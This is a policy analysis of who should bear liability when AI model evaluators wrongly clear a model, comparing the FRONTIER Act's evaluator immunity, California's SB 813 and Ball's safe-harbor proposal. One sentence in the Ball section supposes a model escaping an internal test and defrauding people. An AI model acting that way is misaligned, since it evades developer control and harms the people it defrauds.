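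Section 5(q) also gives evaluators little protection from lawsuits by developers. It would stop a developer that had paid the hospital's victims from recovering the evaluator's share. But a developer is more likely to sue over an unfavorable report that delayed a profitable model, and the immunity does not apply then because no catastrophe has happened. The section therefore protects an IVO that wrongly clears a model but not one that wrongly warns about it. Contract terms could correct this, but only if the developer agreed.

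Germany's Bundesgerichtshof gave patients a claim against certifiers partly to avoid this imbalance. For large disasters, the FRONTIER Act would create it by statute.

### What would discipline an IVO

The bill relies mainly on the license. An applicant must submit its testing methods, its procedure for correcting problems, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.

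The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if a model it verified turns out to have lacked adequate precautions, even if the IVO was careful. The IVO can avoid this only by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The Under Secretary must also revoke the license if the IVO's methods become obsolete, or if the IVO loses its independence or breaks its obligations under the section.

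An evaluator could therefore lose its entire business for an honest mistake but owe nothing for a careless one. The threat of revocation may work well while there are many IVOs. With only two or three, the Under Secretary would have a strong reason to avoid making the finding that triggers revocation, as prosecutors had with KPMG in 2005. The bill lets the Under Secretary write rules on corrective action, which could allow a milder response, but it authorizes no fines against IVOs.

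The ban on lying has a similar gap. Section 5(o) prohibits an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation or omission in a report, but the section's civil penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation apply only to developers. The Attorney General could perhaps seek an injunction ordering an IVO to comply, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke its license. Because IVOs submit their reports to the Under Secretary, prosecutors could also use the general federal law against knowingly giving false information to the government. Immunity from claims for loss would not prevent a prosecution. A drafter could close most of the gap by extending the civil penalties to IVOs.

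Some of the other controls are good. An IVO must report at least every six months, describe any limits on its access, and warn the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. It must issue a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds. The Under Secretary can order a new assessment to check an earlier one, much as PCAOB inspectors recheck audits. Both the IVO and the developer must keep the supporting records for five years, but the records might be gone if an old open-weight model injures someone in the sixth year.

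All of this depends on an Under Secretary whose position the bill creates in a single line of its definitions, as *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, another LessWrong post, points out. The bill authorizes no money for licensing and overseeing IVOs. Its supporters regard a limited government role as an advantage. Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for using the industry's specialists while the Commerce Department sets licensing criteria and steps in only when a catastrophe is imminent. That division of labor is reasonable for testing models, but it is less reassuring for overseeing the IVOs themselves if victims cannot sue them.

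### Other drafts and the state of the bill

In June, Obernolte and Trahan circulated a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), in which the immunity was apparently broader. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of that draft from Rep. Trahan's office says that IVOs would be immune from claims of loss from any AI model they had audited, and does not mention a catastrophe. IVOs would also have performed the compliance audits that the July bill gives to unlicensed auditors, and any developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have needed such an audit.

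The June draft had a stronger regulator. It assigned licensing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing body in the Commerce Department, and authorized $100 million a year for three years. It also expressly exempted common law remedies, which include negligence suits, from its restrictions on state law. The July bill restricts state AI laws more narrowly and preserves "generally applicable laws", which should include negligence, but it no longer mentions the common law. CalPERS spent years arguing with the rating agencies over similar wording, so the June wording was better.

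The July bill also dropped the earlier protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives them no way to report a violation. This makes the immunity harder to accept, because the patients would need an insider's evidence to describe willful misconduct before they could see any documents.

The July version of the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, a sponsor of the bill, describes the licensing of IVOs, their access to information and the penalties for developers, but leaves out the immunity in section 5(q).

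Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, would not require evaluators to have a license, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). An immunity like the one in section 5(q) protects only license holders, so it would not work under that bill. Evaluators would remain subject to ordinary negligence law unless the bill protects them in some other way. A drafter should check for such protection in the revised version that Anthropic has promised.

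Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. In August, cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, Targeted News Service reported. The sponsors may have changed the July clause, so anyone using it as a model would need to check for changes first.

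### When the evaluator is the government

Federal officials also evaluate models under the voluntary review that began in 2026. Nobody can sue the United States without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 gives that consent for most negligence by federal employees, but not for decisions that involve policy discretion.

The Supreme Court applied this exception to safety certification in United States v. Varig Airlines (1984). In 1973, a lavatory fire filled a Boeing 707 with smoke near Paris and killed more than 120 people. The claimants said federal regulators had carelessly certified the aircraft even though its waste bin did not meet the fire rules. The regulators had left most of the inspection to the manufacturer and checked only samples of its work. The Court unanimously held that the government was immune because deciding how to allocate a limited number of inspectors was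 a policy choice.

Four years later, in Berkovitz v. United States (1988), the Court clarified the limits of that protection. A baby, Kevan Berkovitz, caught polio from an oral vaccine and was left almost completely paralyzed. His family alleged that one federal agency had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the law required, and that another had approved a batch that failed the safety standards. The Court unanimously let the case go ahead, reasoning that the exception does not apply when an official must follow a specific rule, because the official then has no discretion to exercise.

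Applied to AI, these cases would protect an agency that chose to spend its two weeks with a model on biological weapons instead of cyberattacks, but not one whose official forgot to run a retraining test that a regulation required for every open-weight model. Even then, the patients would face another exception in the same Act, for claims based on misrepresentation. In United States v. Neustadt (1961), a couple who had overpaid for a house because of a careless federal appraisal lost under that exception. The patients would have to argue that their claim was about the missing test, not the wording of the report.

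Section 5(q) would give a private IVO better protection than the government has in the most important situation. Under Berkovitz, victims may be able to sue the government if its evaluator carelessly skips a compulsory test and a catastrophe follows, but they could not sue an IVO for the same failure. Defenders of the clause could reply that the Treasury can pay a large judgment and a nonprofit cannot. That is a good reason to limit what the nonprofit pays, but it doesn't explain why victims should have no claim.

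### The case for immunity

The strongest practical argument for immunity is that without it there may be no evaluators, and a country may be safer with immune evaluators than with none. The credit rating agencies refused to accept liability as experts in 2010. AI evaluators are much smaller, and specialist insurers offer at most $50 million of cover.

Section 5(q) does not solve this problem, however, because it leaves an IVO open to negligence claims after any disaster just below the limits. Those claims could total $1.1 billion if, for example, 50 patients had losses of $2 million each and property damage came to $1 billion. That is 22 times the largest specialist policy, so an evaluator that cannot insure against a $1.2 billion claim could not insure against this one either.

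Immunity might also make evaluators more candid. An evaluator that fears a lawsuit may write vague reports, avoid recording its doubts, or ask to see fewer documents. Ramakrishnan raised a similar concern about developers. The danger seems real for evaluators too, and the PIP rulings gave certifiers a reason to review fewer documents. But an evaluator may also write vaguely to avoid offending its client, and immunity would not remove that motive. A rule that treated an honest, recorded doubt as evidence of care would encourage candor more directly.

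Some evaluators also need protection from the AI developers they examine, which have far more money for lawyers. A developer could ruin a nonprofit evaluator with a lawsuit that the developer expected to lose. As written, the clause offers almost no protection against such lawsuits, although a legislature could easily extend it to cover opinions that a developer dislikes.

Supporters of the bill's auditing system do not necessarily support the immunity. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser, US policy director at AVERI, which promotes independent auditing of frontier AI, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" while asking for unspecified improvements. The sponsors included the immunity in both versions, so they evidently want it, but they give no reason for it in their summaries.

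### The case against immunity

Section 5(q) would remove an evaluator's financial reason to guard against disasters above the limits. The loss is smaller than it may appear, because even without immunity, an evaluator with $50 million at stake would not buy the deep test in the earlier example. It would, however, have a reason to take cheap precautions, such as a retraining test.

Immunity would also prevent the patients from collecting on the evaluator's insurance. Its $50 million of coverage could pay each of the 60 patients about $833,000 if injured people were paid first by law. With immunity and no compensation fund, they would have to rely on a developer that might be bankrupt and an attacker who might never be found.

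Brundage and colleagues accept legal protection for good-faith auditors but oppose a "liability gap". Section 5(q) creates such a gap for property owners. LawAI would let companies divide liability by contract, except for harm to third parties. California business groups went further and wanted AI auditors to be liable for negligence. Businesses have an interest in this rule because they may have to pay for audits and will want compensation for a bad one, but it would also help injured third parties.

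On balance, the arguments for immunity support limits on how much an evaluator pays and on who can take it to court. They do little to support the rule in the July bill, which protects an evaluator whose deliberate deception destroys property and makes the patients' rights depend on whether a 51st person is injured.

### Narrower forms of protection

A legislature can protect evaluators without going as far as section 5(q), and Virginia's rule for independent health reviewers is a much better text for a drafter to start from. These reviewers decide whether an insurer was right to refuse to cover treatment. Under the Code of Virginia's *Independent review organizations to be held harmless*, a reviewer owes no damages to anyone for its opinions unless it acted in bad faith or with gross negligence. The rule also covers employees, agents and contractors, and it protects against claims from insurers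 as well as patients.

Virginia's rule has two exceptions, bad faith and gross negligence, which a drafter could also use separately. If bad faith were the only exception, an evaluator would be immune as long as it honestly believed its report, however little work it had done. That is too generous for a paid professional, since S&P could say that it honestly believed many of its ratings. Adding gross negligence lets victims sue over very serious carelessness, which the statute could define to include skipping a required test without disclosing it.

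The federal Volunteer Protection Act has similar exceptions. It protects a nonprofit's unpaid volunteers from liability unless they caused the harm through willful or criminal misconduct, gross negligence or recklessness. It does not protect the nonprofit itself, so it would be of little use to an organization like METR.

Another federal statute, which covers organizations that review the quality of care for Medicare, protects a reviewer from liability only if it took due care. The government also pays the reviewer's reasonable costs of defending lawsuits over the work. A similar rule for AI evaluators would address the fear that a developer could bankrupt a small evaluator with a hopeless claim. Congress could limit payment to cases the evaluator wins, so that careless evaluators get no subsidy.

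A cap on liability would deal with the insurance problem more directly than immunity does. The SAFETY Act of 2002 requires sellers of approved antiterrorism technology to carry an amount of insurance that the government sets, and limits their liability to that amount. Under the same rule, an AI evaluator required to carry $50 million of cover would be liable for no more than $50 million, which its insurer would pay, so the evaluator could stay in business.

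The table applies these rules to patients injured in the large version of the hospital attack, on the assumption that the regulations require a retraining test.

| Rule | Evaluator ran the test badly | Evaluator forgot the test | Evaluator hid a failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5(q) | No claim | No claim | Claim, with clear and convincing proof of willful misconduct |
| Immunity except for bad faith | No claim | No claim | Full claim |
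| Immunity except for bad faith or gross negligence | Usually no claim | Probably a full claim | Full claim |
| Negligence with a cap | Claim up to the cap | Claim up to the cap | Full claim, if the cap excludes deliberate wrongdoing |
| Immunity with a fund | Payment from the fund | Payment from the fund | Payment from the fund |

Of these options, only a fund would also pay the patients when the evaluator had made no mistake, and it need not be very expensive. Covering the 60 patients' $120 million in losses would take $30 million a year for four years, or $6 million a year from each of the five or so largest developers. A company must spend at least $10 billion on AI in three years to be in that group, so the fee would be less than 0.2 percent of its annual AI spending. Compensating the property owners as well would cost 11 times as much, and they can usually buy their own insurance.

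A fund by itself gives an evaluator no reason to be careful. Congress addressed this problem in 1976, when insurers refused to cover the makers of a swine flu vaccine. It let injured people claim against the federal government, which could then recover the money from a negligent manufacturer. A fund for AI victims could work the same way. It would pay them without requiring them to investigate the evaluator. A public agency with access to the unredacted reports would decide whether to recover the money from the evaluator, up to a limit that the evaluator's insurance could cover.

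## Deciding whether a clearance should also protect the developer

Patients hurt in the hospital attack would normally sue the developer before the evaluator. Some proposals would protect a cleared developer from such claims, as a reward for submitting to evaluation. A legislature has to judge that reward together with the evaluator's liability, because if the clearance shields the developer and another rule shields the evaluator, the patients can sue only the attacker, who may be unknown or unable to pay.

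Even without a shield, a clearance can shift liability from the developer to the evaluator, because it can be used as evidence. The developer would tell the jury that it hired competent outsiders and followed their advice, and the patients would reply that the developer knew the evaluator had never tried retraining the model. Suppose jurors would otherwise blame the developer for 30 percent of the $1.2 billion loss and the evaluator for 10 percent. If the clearance persuades them to blame each for 20 percent, the evaluator's share rises from $120 million to $240 million.

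### The shield California considered

In March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney rewrote California's SB 813 to create private AI certifiers, which the state's Attorney General would designate, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A certificate would give defendants an "affirmative defense", which defeats a claim even if the claimant proves every element of it. The defense would cover personal injury and property damage if the model was certified at the time of the injury, with an exception only for intentional misconduct.

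*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a Senate Judiciary Committee staff analysis for an April hearing, objected that this defense protected far more than developers. It described a hypothetical company that notices serious faults in the certified AI driving its cars, puts the cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could sue neither the company nor the developer. Such a company would also have a reason not to look for faults, since knowing about them might make its conduct look intentional. Read literally, the defense even covered the certifier, which could have used its own certificate to defend against a claim that it had certified the model carelessly.

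The staff also expected developers to take a "check-the-box" approach, doing the minimum needed for certification and then no longer looking for new risks. Certifiers competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards, and the worst penalty they faced for misconduct was losing their designation. The Attorney General had to designate at least one certifier, could not modify the certifier's plan, and would rely heavily on the certifier's audit of its own independence. The bill's sponsor, an organization called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

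Supporters, including a group of academics, replied that AI changes too quickly for ordinary agencies to keep up and that developers need an incentive to follow current standards. Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents claimants' lawyers, said that courts already let a developer argue that it met a good standard, so the shield would matter most when the certifier's standard was inadequate. This objection is strong, but it barely accounts for a careful developer's wish to know in advance that it will win.

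McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a much weaker protection, a "rebuttable presumption" that the developer had taken reasonable care. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that a claimant could overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption. Claimants must prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption might have made little difference once the patients' expert testified about the missing retraining test. For a presumption to matter, the drafter has to specify how much evidence defeats it.

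Both 2025 versions also suited open-weight models poorly, because protection depended on the certificate being in force when the victim was injured. If a certifier found a flaw and withdrew its certificate a year after release, the developer would lose its protection but could not recall the model. The developer would therefore have a strong reason to press the certifier to keep quiet about flaws. The patients could also argue that nobody had ever certified the attacker's retrained version.

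### What California enacted

By January 2026, the bill no longer included the liability shield. It now created a state commission to designate IVOs, and its supporters had to explain why a developer would volunteer for an assessment. In the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), the trade association TechNet complains that the framework "lacks clear incentives". The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff had suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of an incentive. A legislature can also avoid the problem by making audits compulsory, as Illinois did, because it then doesn't need to offer developers immunity to get them to cooperate.

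The rule on lawsuits came from a July amendment, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) sets out. Lawmakers later dropped the commission and gave its work to the existing Government Operations Agency. Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026.

Under the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that an audit took place under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a lawsuit claiming that someone's development, modification or use of AI caused harm. Courts would have done much the same without this provision, but it prevents a developer from arguing that a clearance settles the case.

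The clause has three weaknesses that a drafter copying it should fix:

- It refers to the fact of an audit, not to its quality or result. An audit that found serious problems is just as relevant as a clean one, and the judge should tell jurors so.
- It applies to an audit under a standard "identified under this chapter". The July version had a commission to publish such standards. The final law tells the agency to consider existing standards when it sets criteria for IVOs, and to hold working groups on identifying standards, so the parties could dispute which ones count.
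- It covers claims about developing, modifying or using AI. A claim that an evaluator tested a model carelessly may fall outside it.

California will not have IVOs immediately, because the agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the rules for designating them. The law itself takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the announcement from McNerney's office. Applicants must submit their qualifications and proposed testing methods. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and are free from the control of the companies they assess. Developers may pay an IVO at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but an IVO can still attract more clients by being lenient.

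The agency must also write procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. These must account for misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor records, failure to follow appropriate standards, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. The law provides for no fines. It also does not require IVOs to carry insurance, so a designated IVO might have no money to pay a claim.

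The law has no rule on the liability of IVOs themselves, so ordinary California law applies. *Bily* governs financial losses, and the more generous rules on physical injury govern the patients' claims. Breaking a standard does not by itself create liability under the law, so the patients would still have to prove negligence. Designation might help them a little, because an IVO that had described its expertise to the state would struggle to convince a jury that it had none.

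California does not require developers to hire an IVO to develop or release a model. BSA, a software industry group, nevertheless warned that the law could create an expectation that a state-designated IVO is necessary. That seems plausible in court, because if most large developers obtain an IVO's assessment, the patients' lawyer will ask why this developer did not, and replying that the law made it optional only partly answers the question.

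### Ball's case for a safe harbor

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes the fullest argument for the kind of shield that California abandoned. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored SB 813. Under his proposal, a government commission would license several competing private bodies. A developer could choose one, meet its published safety standards and undergo a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort over other people's misuse of its models.

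The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also remain liable for its own use of a model, for example, if a model escaped from an internal test and began defrauding people. In the hospital case, a certified developer that had been merely careless would owe the patients nothing. Ball's outline gives the certifier no immunity, so the patients could still try to sue the certifier under ordinary law.

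Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and he argues that AI has so many uses that liability for misuse would make its developers answerable for almost anything people do. But he acknowledges that these older industries are among the most heavily regulated in America, whereas his scheme is voluntary. AI also differs from a phone line, which only carries the fraudster's words. A model can do much of an attacker's work, and its developer can train it to refuse.

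He is more persuasive when he argues that liability would create uncertainty, because judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would write the first safety standards in whichever cases reached them, and a single bad ruling could set American developers back during a race with China. A safe harbor would reduce this uncertainty but not remove it, since courts would still have to decide what counts as gross negligence. A regulator could provide some of the same predictability without a safe harbor by setting a minimum list of tests.

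Another worry is that claimants will sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, a Chinese AI agent built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Someone harmed by a company's use of Manus would find Anthropic the easiest target, even if Anthropic had contributed very little to the harm. This is a fair complaint about joint and several liability, but limiting each defendant's liability to its share of responsibility would largely resolve it.

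Ball also argues that any liability for open-weight models would in practice be strict, because a developer could always have been more careful by keeping the model on its own servers. A court could avoid this by asking whether the release was reasonable given what careful testing showed. But a jury that has just heard from 60 injured patients may still decide that publishing the model was careless in itself.

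As a solution, he suggests that certifiers could write separate standards for open-weight models, but he doesn't say whether those standards would require a retraining test or what result a model would need to pass. Those details matter most because they determine whether the standards would have protected the hospital patients at all.

Finally, Ball reports that victims receive about half of the money paid out in tort cases, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal vaccine compensation program. That difference supports replacing lawsuits with a fund, but his proposal doesn't include one, so victims of ordinary carelessness would lose the compensation they can now get through lawsuits.

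A reader commenting on Ball's earlier essay, *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025), similarly objected that most of Ball's arguments concern how a developer and its customer should divide a loss, while the central dispute is between a careless developer and an injured stranger who has no contract with it. In the same essay, Ball doubts that liability alone does much to make companies guard against catastrophes. He may be right, but that is a reason to add inspections, not to remove the incentive liability does provide.

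### Would losing the license stop lenient certifiers?

Ball anticipates that developers will seek out the most lenient certifier. If a certifier is negligent, the commission can revoke its license, and every developer it certified then loses protection. Each developer therefore has a reason to avoid a certifier that is careless with other developers.

Under the invented numbers used earlier for cheap and deep tests, this seems to help, but not enough. A certifier that clears 10 models a year has about a 4 percent chance that one of them will cause a disaster if it uses cheap tests, compared with 1 percent if it uses deep tests. A developer would pay an extra $2 million to join the stricter certifier if losing its protection would cost it about $68 million. But a developer that had no part in the disaster would lose only its protection against damages over its own model. For one cheaply tested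 model, those expected damages are at most $4.8 million, and the developer could avoid some of them by moving quickly to another certifier.

Revocation would be a much stronger threat if it also exposed the developer to claims over the disaster its model had caused. Ball does not specify whether it would, but a drafter should. The commission may also hesitate to revoke a license because, with only a few certifiers, revoking one could remove protection from several of the country's largest AI companies at once.

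Ball offers a milder version in which the safe harbor covers only harm below some limit, such as $500 million of property damage. Above the limit, the developer would have either a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection. The safe harbor would cover the small hospital attack, with its $300 million of property losses, but not the large one. This version is almost the reverse of the immunity in the FRONTIER Act bill. Ball recognizes that a neutral party would have to estimate the damage before any lawsuit, which could itself cause a long dispute.

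### Lawsuits, conditional immunity and compensation funds

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel 2025), a report for the advocacy group ARI, compares immunity of this kind with two alternatives. The "stick" is ordinary liability, the "carrot" is immunity in return for audits or disclosure, and the "net" is a fund that pays victims without deciding who was at fault. The report covers everyday harm from AI agents, such as an agent that spent $31 on eggs without permission, but not catastrophes. Its comparison is still useful for the hospital case, but Haykel's optimism about some remedies may not be justified there.

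Lawsuits can compensate victims and deter carelessness. Haykel worries that claimants will struggle to prove fault when several companies have contributed to a product and the industry has no settled standard of care. He suggests that if an injury resulted from a departure from published best practice, courts should presume the developer liable unless it proves otherwise. This is the reverse of California's 2025 presumption. His presumption would help the patients considerably if best practice already included retraining tests.

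Haykel worries that conditional immunity would leave certifiers "competing on laxity" and that the least responsible developers might stay out of a voluntary scheme. He also doubts that California's Attorney General would have the expertise to recognize a certifier using outdated methods. In August 2025 he was still describing SB 813 as providing an affirmative defense, which the presumption had replaced three months earlier, but his criticisms apply to any substantial protection from liability.

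Haykel would consider narrower shields. One would apply only in a particular setting. The federal RISE Act bill, for example, would protect developers from claims over errors when licensed professionals such as doctors use their products, provided the developers publish detailed documentation. Another would cap a certified developer's damages. A third would bar claims by customers who had contracted to use the product but leave bystanders free to sue. The third suits the hospital case best, because the software company that built its scheduling product on the model could negotiate terms with the developer, and the patients would keep their claim.

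A compensation fund would pay victims fastest, because they would need to prove only that they had suffered a kind of harm it covers. But nobody has the data to set contributions accurately, and developers that expect the fund to pay may spend less on safety. If joining is voluntary, the safest developers may stay out to avoid subsidizing the others. Haykel points to the federal oil spill fund, which can pay victims first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible. He also suggests making immunity conditional on both an audit and participation in a compensation scheme. That condition seems close to essential for a developer shield, because otherwise injured patients would bear the losses that the developer no longer has to cover.

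### The four combinations

The table applies each combination of rules to the $1.2 billion of property losses in the large hospital attack. It assumes that the attacker is never found, that the developer can pay $800 million and the evaluator $50 million, and that the victims could prove their case against both and collect everything either has. Patients would also claim their own losses of $120 million from the same money.

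| Who is protected | Who bears the $1.2 billion | What the developer has reason to do | What the evaluator has reason to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Developer $800 million, evaluator $50 million, victims $350 million | Pay for a deep test and act on the result | Take cheap precautions, refuse doubtful models, or leave the market |
| Developer only | Evaluator $50 million, victims $1.15 billion | Look for the most lenient evaluator whose clearance counts | Take cheap precautions, charge more, or demand an indemnity from the developer |
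| Evaluator only | Developer $800 million, victims $400 million | Pay for a deep test and choose an evaluator that will do it properly | Satisfy the client and keep its license |
| Both | Victims $1.2 billion | Look for the cheapest and most lenient evaluator | Clear models quickly, as far as its license allows |

Whether a clearance protects the developer matters far more than whether it protects the evaluator, both for the victims' compensation and for the quality of the test. In the earlier example, paying an extra $2 million for a deep test would save a developer with $800 million at stake at least $2.4 million in expected damages, but it would save a developer with a complete shield nothing.

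An absolute defense also lets a bad clearance protect the developer as well as a good one, because the court never considers how much work the evaluator did. Compulsory credit ratings had a similar weakness. Under California's rule, by contrast, the patients can show the jury that an evaluator did little work, so a lenient clearance protects the developer less.

Protecting only the developer also leaves the evaluator as the only solvent defendant. Evaluators with money or insurance to lose will then be cautious or refuse the work. Developers will prefer an evaluator with almost nothing, which risks little by being lenient. If a developer instead reimburses a better-funded evaluator for any claims, it gives up part of its protection. A legislature that protects only the developer should make that protection depend on the evaluator having enough insurance to pay a substantial claim.

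California's final law protects neither the developer nor the evaluator. Ball's proposal protects only the developer, and the FRONTIER Act bill protects only the evaluator in the largest disasters. SB 813's first AI version, read literally, protected both.

Two legislatures could also protect both the developer and the evaluator by accident. Suppose a state shields certified developers on the assumption that victims can sue the evaluator, and Congress later enacts the FRONTIER Act's immunity. Victims of a large enough attack would then have no claim against the developer and could sue the evaluator only for willful misconduct. TechNet's letter to the Assembly committee mentions an IVO bill in Ohio (HB 628) and a pilot program in Connecticut (SB 5), so other states may soon face this choice. A state that wants a developer shield can prevent this by providing that the shield does not apply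 where another law bars the victim's claim against the evaluator.
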